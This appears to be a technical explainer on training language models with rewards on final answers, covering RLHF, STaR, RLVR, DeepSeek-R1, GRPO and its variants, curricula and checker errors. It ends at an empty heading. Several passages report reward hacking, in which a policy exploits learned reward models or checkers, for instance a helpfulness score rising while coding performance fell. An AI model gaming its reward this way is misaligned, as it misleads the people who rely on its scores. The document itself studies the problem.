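# Rewarding the Outcome of a Chain of Thought to Train Tool Use, Planning and Factual Accuracy

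## From rewarding the manner of answers to rewarding the result of reasoning

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write, the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters (billions of numbers) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the base model useful.

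A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. It may include arithmetic, a false start, a check of an earlier line, or a call to an outside tool such as a search engine. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so an early step can change the final answer. This allows a simple training method, in which developers let the model write a trace, check only the result, and raise the probability of everything the model wrote if the result is right. Developers began using this method on a large scale in late 2024. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score came from human preferences, and people still often call the newer method RLHF.

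### Three steps with human judges

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A historical example for language models is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

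The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

For the second step the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. They ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. On these pairs the team trained a separate reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the training minimized

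$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In words: the gap between two scores should match the log odds that a contractor would pick the first answer over the second. Only the gap matters. The absolute level of the score is arbitrary, and the team simply shifted it so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

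The third step was the reinforcement learning. The model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of the field) received one of about 31,000 prompts and wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximize was, leaving out a term that some versions added to preserve skills from pretraining,

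$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the model from step one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments. A policy optimized hard enough against the reward model will find answers that it scores higher than the contractors would.

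Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But their preferences were a noisy signal. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models fitted to some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the others about 70% of the time. No step in the training loop compared an answer with a known correct one.

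### How far "style" describes it

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a small example of what this kind of training changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B correctly continues with George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties, as if completing a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models gave the correct name, and post-training changed the text around it.

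Lambert splits post-training into three kinds of work. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of question and answer. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, fits the model to human taste, and Lambert says it mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then raises performance in domains where a program can check the answer.

The mix of InstructGPT's training prompts fits this account. About 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, such as writing a story about a bear at the beach, which has no right answer to check. About 18% were for classification or question answering.

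Still, the contractors judged more than style. Ouyang and colleagues instructed them to consider truthfulness and had them mark on the rating form whether an answer contained a hallucination, meaning invented material. This preference training helped improve accuracy. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

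Two details limit what these results show. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, the team prioritized helpfulness during training, and told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The hallucination figure also comes from tasks where the contractor had the source text on the same screen as the answer, which made invented sentences fairly easy to spot. Finding the wrong step in a long derivation is a different task, and there seems little reason to expect contractors' preferences to reflect such errors reliably. RLHF can therefore reward correctness roughly to the extent that the judge can recognize it.

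### Keeping only the reasoning that worked

For some questions nobody needs to judge, because the answer is already on file. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on that observation in the same month that the InstructGPT paper appeared. They started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of questions with answers but no worked reasoning. The loop ran as follows:

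1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write a trace and an answer for every question in the dataset.
2. Throw away every trace that ended in a wrong answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and ask for a trace again. If the new trace reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start over with the improved model.

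This looks like supervised learning, but the filter in step 2 makes it a close relative of reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model's answer $\hat y$ matches the correct answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to move the parameters to earn more reward is then

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\,\big],$$

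where $\hat r_i$ is the trace for question $x_i$. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is the reward. It multiplies wrong attempts by zero, which is what discarding them amounts to, and for right attempts it raises the probability of the trace and the answer together. Nothing in the formula looks at whether the trace makes sense.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and GPT-3, which is thirty times larger, reached 73.0% when fine-tuned that way. On grade-school word problems, the method scored 10.7%, nearly double the 5.8% from answer-only tuning but still very low.

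Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the method that have persisted since. First, the model must already produce enough correct traces to learn from. The older and smaller GPT-2 did not, so it could not start the loop even on addition. Second, a model can reach the right answer by luck. With five options, it picks the right one about a fifth of the time whatever its reasoning. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, they also collected more bad reasoning with correct answers, and the models they trained on it performed worse.

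### A name, and two models that made it famous

The method got its present name in *Tülu 3*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI in which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released a family of open models with the data and code for their post-training. After supervised and preference tuning, they added a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if a check confirmed its answer, and called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same book on RLHF, Lambert recalls that their first choice was "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team dropped that name because many checkable tasks have no single true answer. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the model puts its answer in a marked box, and a few lines of code compare the contents with 77. A programming task, however, has many correct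 solutions, so the check runs the submitted code against test cases.

Tülu 3 reports scores after each training stage, which shows the effect of each kind of reward. In the largest version, preference tuning raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%, while the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. The verifiable-reward stage then raised MATH to 67.3% and AlpacaEval 2 only to 51.4%. The two stages clearly improved different abilities, but the training problems for the last stage came from the same families as some of the tests, so the results are weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of problem. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the score stayed between 55 and 56 through all three stages.

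OpenAI had already demonstrated the approach at scale when it announced o1-preview in September 2024, two months before the Tülu 3 report introduced the name. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this type of training. The improvement was largest in mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, OpenAI's general model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems and the December 2024 version of o1 solved 79.2%. These figures come from a comparison by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took the o1 score from official reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

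DeepSeek's own model followed in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described its training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* and released the weights, which makes it a much easier case to examine. They began with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which they trained a large base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems, without first using supervised fine-tuning.

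The reward for R1-Zero gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy part checked whether the final answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests. The format part checked whether the model put its reasoning between the designated opening and closing markers. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. The team left learned reward models out of this training because, in their experience, a policy under long training finds ways to exploit them. Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favoured the attempts that scored above the average for their question.

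Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common answer among several attempts counted as the model's answer. The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over training. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", came to appear five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one widely quoted trace, an intermediate version of the model stops while squaring an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts the problem again.

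Nobody had asked the model to do any of this, which is the strongest reason to think that rewarding the result can reshape the reasoning before it. The details call for some caution, however, because the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200 and reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The spikes in "wait" came at roughly the same time. Longer attempts leave room for more second thoughts, and a word count cannot separate that effect from a change in how the model works through a problem, or show how often the second thoughts fixed anything. The base model was also pretrained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, so it is disputed whether the reward created these habits or drew them out.

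### Two rewards in one model

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for the public, Guo and colleagues brought back most of the older training methods. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces (a "cold start"), then ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards plus a bonus for staying in one language. They followed this with another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a second stage of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with scores from learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

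DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a version revised to cover R1, explains the order as a way to protect reasoning while it was fragile, with preference rewards becoming feasible once the earlier stages had made it solid. DeepSeek says it kept the phase short to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

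The scores below, all from Guo and colleagues, compare R1-Zero with R1 just before and just after that final stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % solved) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference, % wins) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference, % wins) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
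| SimpleQA (obscure facts, % correct) | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good as the finished model at competition mathematics, but far behind it on tests that approximate user preference. This agrees with Tülu 3, though the effects of the two kinds of reward are less clearly separated here, because the final stage mixed both and the programming rating also rose.

RLHF is reinforcement learning in which the score comes from human preferences, usually through a reward model. In RLVR, the score comes from a verifier, typically a program, that decides whether the result is correct. Much of what people call RLHF when they talk about reasoning models is RLVR, and no human judges the results. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, while a process reward scores individual steps of the trace.

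The two distinctions cut across each other, since a preference score can be an outcome reward too. R1's helpfulness model read only the final summary and ignored the trace, while its safety model read both. (Even the "human" in human feedback needs a footnote in this case: the comparisons behind the helpfulness model were judgements by another DeepSeek model, V3.)

Reasoning models are trained with both RLHF and verifiable rewards. Lambert lists 26 technical reports on such models from 2025 alone, and notes that they still go through large amounts of RLHF. The share of training that went to verifiable rewards changed, and so did the order of the stages. When a current model does something well, a controlled comparison is therefore needed to tell which reward was responsible.

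### Three claims and what would support them

The first claim made for outcome rewards is that they teach a model to use tools, which includes deciding when to run a search or a piece of code and what to do with the results. R1 is not evidence for this, because it could not use search engines or calculators. Guo and colleagues listed this among its limitations and added that a training environment for tool use should not be hard to build. Good evidence would come from a model that was rewarded only for its final answer, not for calling tools, and that after training outperformed both its earlier self with the same tools and an identical model given the same training without tools. An increase in tool calls would not be enough, since a model can make calls that contribute nothing to the answer.

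The claim about planning is that models learn to work at more than one level, choosing an approach, carrying out its parts, and revising the approach when a part fails. The word counts from R1-Zero are only weak evidence of revision. Better evidence would come from tasks where a program can check the plan as well as the answer, from problems longer than those in training, or from experiments that change a plan partway through a trace to see whether the later steps follow the change.

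Truthfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because it can mean giving more correct answers or making fewer false statements. A model that starts guessing at every question it used to decline will give more correct answers but also make more false statements. The SimpleQA row in the table gives only the share of correct answers, about 30% for both R1-Zero and R1, and doesn't show whether the other 70% were confident errors or admissions of ignorance. A proper test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, on factual questions outside the training problems, and state clearly how each of the three was rewarded in training.

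## How a reward on the final answer changes the reasoning before it

The training loop that Zelikman and colleagues built in 2022 discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer. Current methods keep the wrong attempts and use them for comparison. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, but the reward is a single number, so these methods have no direct information about which tokens helped. To the extent that they work, it is because training repeats the comparison over a very large number of attempts.

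### One training step

For each question in a batch, the model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts. A checker scores each final answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, usually the average score on the same question. It adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in a rollout becomes more likely in its context if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The updated model then writes the rollouts for the next batch.

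The rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient, an old result in reinforcement learning. Write $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the output $o$ (trace and answer together) when given question $q$, and $R(o)$ for the reward. The aim is to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ over the model's own outputs, and the direction in which it rises fastest is

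$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(o)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output, $o_{<t}$ is everything the output contains before it, and $|o|$ is the number of tokens. The sum appears because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each term is the direction in parameter space that makes one token more likely at the point where the model wrote it, and $R(o)$ multiplies all of them by the same number. The formula contains no derivative of $R$, so the checker can be any program that returns a score. (If a tool returned some of the text in the trace, developers leave those tokens out of the sum, since the model did not write them.)

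This estimate is very noisy because a batch holds a limited number of rollouts, each with an all-or-nothing score. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from $R(o)$ reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output. The probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to one, so any changes in them cancel and the baseline term averages to zero. A positive baseline also makes wrong attempts contribute to the gradient, since their score of 0 becomes negative.

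Researchers at DeepSeek chose a particularly simple baseline when they introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm later used for R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

A result counts for more when it is unusual for the problem. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.43$, gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58, which sum to zero over the eight attempts. If the model had got six right instead, each right attempt would receive only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

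The older algorithm, PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network that estimates the expected score at every token. In principle, each token can therefore get a different advantage. GRPO does without this network, which saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training it well, but it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

### Clipping and the penalty for drift

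The full quantity that GRPO maximizes adds two safeguards:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\Big],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big),$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

The outer average runs over questions and sampled groups. $L_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$, averaged over its tokens, and $C_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token before the penalty. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model gives a token, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the rollout. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often take several update steps on the same batch (Lambert gives one to four as common practice). The ratio is needed because, after the first step, the current model is no longer the one that wrote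 the rollouts.

At the start $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1. The clip function keeps it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. In a correct rollout, the update raises a token's probability until it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the token. The objective then becomes flat, so this batch doesn't raise the probability further. In an incorrect rollout, the update stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that clipping only stops changes that have already gone far enough. If a token in a correct rollout has become less likely, the update still raises its probability. With a single update per batch, as in the DeepSeekMath experiments, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

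A percentage limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability is much tighter for rare tokens than for common ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *DAPO*, which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. The model can therefore reinforce its usual continuations much faster than it can take up unusual ones. In their early runs, they found that the model's attempts at some questions became almost identical. When they raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, the attempts stayed more varied. This variety matters for reasoning because the token that begins a new approach or a re-examination of an earlier line may be one the model rarely writes at first.

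The other safeguard, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is a drift penalty like the one in InstructGPT's training, measured against a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. DeepSeek estimates the drift at each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to the token. This is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and Yu and colleagues removed the term altogether. They argue that a model learning to write long traces has to move a long way from where it began, so a penalty for moving makes little sense. Lambert reports that many reasoning projects have done the same. RLHF needed the penalty more, because it relied on a learned reward model.

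### Which steps get the credit

Suppose one of the two right rollouts in the example contains a pointless detour, such as converting metres to feet and back. Every token of the detour gets the same advantage, +1.73, as the line that solved the problem. The six wrong rollouts may contain pages of sound algebra before a slip near the end, and the update makes that algebra less likely along with the slip. The method cannot determine from a single rollout which steps were useful.

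The comparison across rollouts partly corrects this. If the detour appears in one of the two right rollouts and in three of the six wrong ones, it gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which add up to zero. A helpful step that appears in both right rollouts and only one wrong one gets a total of about +2.89. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general version. For right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside clipping, the drift penalty and the division by length, the update from one question is exactly

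$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of right rollouts, $\bar s_+$ is the average over them of the gradient of the log-probability, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Whatever the right and wrong rollouts have in common drops out of the difference.

The cancellation is rarely exact in practice. If the detour occurs at random in half of all rollouts, both right rollouts will contain it a quarter of the time, and the update will reinforce it much as it would a useful step. These accidents make the detour more likely on some questions and less likely on others, so they average out over a long training run. The same phrase also appears in a different context in each rollout, so the cancellation is approximate even when the counts match.

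Some useless text remains no matter how many attempts are averaged. Training has no net effect on a habit that appears in every attempt, so the habit stays. It also reinforces habits that accompany right answers without causing them. If a model tends to write "this confirms the result" when a problem has gone smoothly, that phrase will appear more often in right rollouts, and training will make it more common whether or not the model confirmed anything. Rewarding only the final answer also fails to correct a flawed argument that reliably reaches the right answer, which is one reason some developers reward individual steps as well.

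The factor $1/|o_i|$ in the GRPO objective also distorts training, because it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. A wrong answer of 500 tokens and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens receive the same total penalty, so each token of the long one is penalized a tenth as much. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may account for some of the growth in response length that DeepSeek saw while training R1-Zero, growth that is often taken as a sign that the model had learned to think for longer.

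The simplest fix is to divide by a constant, as that paper proposes in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Yu and colleagues instead sum the loss over all tokens in the group and divide by the number of tokens, so that a token counts the same in a short rollout as in a long one. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes this token-level version as widely adopted in standard software libraries. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the token-level loss raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but they found that it made training more stable and length growth healthier.

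### When a group gives no signal

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the eight traces contribute nothing to the update. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. The table gives the chance of a mixed group, which contains at least one right and one wrong rollout.

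| Success rate on the question | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The figures are symmetric, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it gets right 1% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. As a model improves during training, more of its questions become too easy. Yu and colleagues saw the share of groups in which every answer was right rise steadily through their runs.

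Mixed groups also differ in the strength of their training signal. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.50 when four of eight rollouts are right and 0.33 when only one is. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so the factor becomes $\sigma^2$, or 0.25 and 0.11, and the hard question gets even less weight relative to the evenly split one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy questions as a bias to remove. Lambert points out a drawback of removing it, since a question on which only one rollout succeeded may be just the kind the model can learn most from.

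Yu and colleagues discard the empty groups and keep drawing questions and generating rollouts until mixed groups fill the batch, a method they call dynamic sampling. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, adding one change at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and the other changes, including the higher clipping limit and a gentler treatment of overlong answers, raised the score to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. DeepSeek had reached 47% by applying its R1-Zero method to the same base model, with twice as many training steps. Since Yu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, the gain from dynamic sampling may depend partly on the earlier changes.

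Discarding groups means generating rollouts that are never used for training. Yu and colleagues say that this barely affected their total training time, because the model needed fewer steps and each batch had to wait for its longest rollouts anyway. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) finds that dynamic sampling substantially increases the compute required and does not guarantee better results on the task. The benefit probably depends on how many groups would otherwise be empty and on how the training system schedules its work.

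The filter keeps questions that the model never solves from taking up space in the batch, but it doesn't help the model learn to solve them. Sampling more rollouts for hard questions can partly help. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts give 95% of the signal of a very large group when the model solves a question half the time, but 69 are needed when it succeeds 5% of the time. Reusing earlier successes can also partly help. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that samples in stages and stops once an attempt succeeds. If every attempt fails, it adds a correct answer that the model gave to the same question earlier in training, so the model must have solved the question at least once.

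The remaining option is to change the questions. A curriculum selects or orders training problems so that the model can solve many of them some of the time, and reaches harder ones once its success rate on them is no longer close to zero. A curriculum can also order problems by subject. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) starts with mathematics, using correctness as the only reward and the same filter for mixed groups, then moves to broader reasoning. The usual argument for curricula is practical, but there is now also a proof, for one small task, that leaving out the easy examples can stop learning altogether.

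### A task that needs intermediate steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a puzzle they call chain identification. The input lists the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, followed by a starting point, and the task is to name the last item of the chain that contains the starting point. Suppose the links are 3→7, 5→1, 7→2, 1→8, 2→6 and 8→4, and the starting point is 7. The chain goes from 7 to 2 to 6, so the answer is 6. The model may write any number of intermediate items. The attempt ends when it writes the last item of either chain, and the reward is 1 if that item is the correct answer.

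For long chains, the intermediate items are necessary. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it writes a token. The paper proves that for any fixed number of layers, there are versions of the puzzle that the network cannot reliably answer in one step. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and the widely believed conjecture that the circuit classes $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ. Even a single-layer network can solve the puzzle if it can write intermediate items, because each item becomes input for the next step.

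The reward does not determine how the network should do this. A network that walks forward along the chain, one link at a time, earns close to the full reward. So does one that mostly steps backward, occasionally steps forward, and almost never leaves its chain, because it eventually reaches the right end, though this can take arbitrarily long. The researchers wanted to know which strategy policy gradient training would produce.

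The result depends on the training examples. Let $n$ be the length of the chains and $c$ the proportion of easy examples, which start within some fixed distance of the end of their chain. By the main theorem, after training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, each step the network takes is a step forward along the chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. So rewarding only the final item teaches the network to traverse the chain step by step, and for fixed $c$ and $\varepsilon$ the training time grows with the square of the chain length.

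The companion theorem covers training without easy examples, where every starting point is at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The network's behaviour then stays within $\varepsilon$ of where it began until the training time reaches about $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $n$ is the length of the chain and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Because this time grows exponentially with $n$, the network in effect never learns when the chain is long.

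An untrained network sometimes jumps to a distant item instead of a neighbouring one, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump before arriving, so it finishes at the correct end about half the time, however good its other steps were. If it starts one or two links away, it has a fair chance of arriving before it jumps. Stepping forward then noticeably improves the reward, and because the network treats all items alike, what it learns near the end of the chain also works everywhere else.

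On the hard examples the untrained network is right about half the time, so nearly every group of eight would be mixed and, unlike the empty groups described above, would pass dynamic sampling. Comparing the rollouts would still be useless, because luck separates the right ones from the wrong ones. Learning therefore requires both a mixed group and steps whose quality affects the result.

The theorems apply to a much simpler system than a language model. The network has a single layer with linear attention (attention is the operation that lets each position draw on earlier ones), and training changes only one of its two parameter matrices. It can write items but not links, and it cannot repeat the previous item. Training follows the exact average gradient in continuous time, without sampling noise. The network also starts with a slight bias toward stepping forward rather than backward, which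 represents what a model learns in pretraining. The proof shows that the reward amplifies this weak existing tendency, but does not establish whether the reward could create one.

Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications in experiments on the same puzzle, training both matrices from small random values with sampled rollouts. With chains of 12 items, the network solved 99.3% of test puzzles, 94.2% of them by walking straight along the chain. In another experiment with 12-item chains, they trained the network only on starting points at most four links from the end, and it solved every test puzzle, including those that needed 11 steps.

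They then trained an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on a more realistic task. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations in which 15 variables depended on one another, and the model had to find the value of one of them. The reward depended on the final answer and the required format. All the tests used the hardest problems, in which the longest chain of dependencies had 14 links. Every answer was 0 or 1, so guessing would score 50%. After training on only the hardest problems, the model got 52.9% right, so it had learned almost nothing. It got 96.2% after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that left out the hardest level. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different developer, showed the same pattern, with 50.2% after training on only the hardest problems and 99.3% after training on the mixture.

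The mixture's greater variety does not explain the result. The researchers compared two training sets, each with three levels of difficulty and the same share of problems at the hardest level. The Qwen model reached 96.8% when trained on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% when trained on levels 13, 14 and 15. Easy problems were not enough by themselves, since a model trained only on very simple ones also failed on the hardest.

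For a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, the researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.1, read 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. It classified 98 as following the efficient procedure of tracing the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then computing forward, although the reward did not depend on the order of the steps.

This task has only two possible answers, so wrong reasoning gets the reward half the time, which makes the reward about as uninformative as an outcome reward can be. When the answer is a three-digit number, lucky guesses are rare and a right answer is much better evidence of sound steps, but hard problems then tend to produce groups in which every rollout is wrong. Easier problems help in both cases, because a model's early, unreliable steps can still affect whether it gets them right.

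## Where the outcome signal comes from

In the chain puzzle, the program that generated the problems also scored the answers, so its scores were always correct. Outside such tasks, every source of scores sometimes rewards a wrong answer (a false positive) or fails to reward a right one (a false negative).

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on these errors, gives a formula for the damage they do. Write $\rho^+$ for the probability that a wrong response earns the reward and $\rho^-$ for the probability that a right one does not. The average reward is then $\rho^+$ for wrong responses and $1-\rho^-$ for right ones. Subtracting the group average removes the part they share, and what remains is a perfect checker's signal multiplied by

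$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

$J$ is the share of right answers a checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7, so training pushes towards right answers 70% as hard as it would with a perfect checker. When $J$ is zero, the checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, so the model can't learn from its rewards which answers are right.

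If a checker's errors are random, as the formula assumes, a mediocre checker mainly slows training down. Real checkers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, and a model that starts producing more of the responses a checker wrongly rewards will collect more reward. The sources in the table therefore differ both in how many mistakes they make and in how easily a model can learn to trigger those mistakes. They are listed roughly from most to least closely tied to the truth.

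| Source of the score | What it reads | Main cost | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | The final answer and an answer key | Finding questions with known answers | A lucky guess | A correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | A program, run on test inputs | Writing good tests and running the code | A bug that no test triggers | A faulty test or a tight time limit |
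| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Translating the problem into that language | A valid proof of a badly translated statement | A sound argument with a step left out |
| Model judge with a rubric | The reply and a list of criteria | Writing criteria and running the judge | A reply that only appears to meet them | A good reply that the criteria did not foresee |
| Human preference | Two replies to the same prompt | Paying people to compare them | A convincing wrong reply | A correct reply that reads badly |

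### Answer keys, tests and proofs

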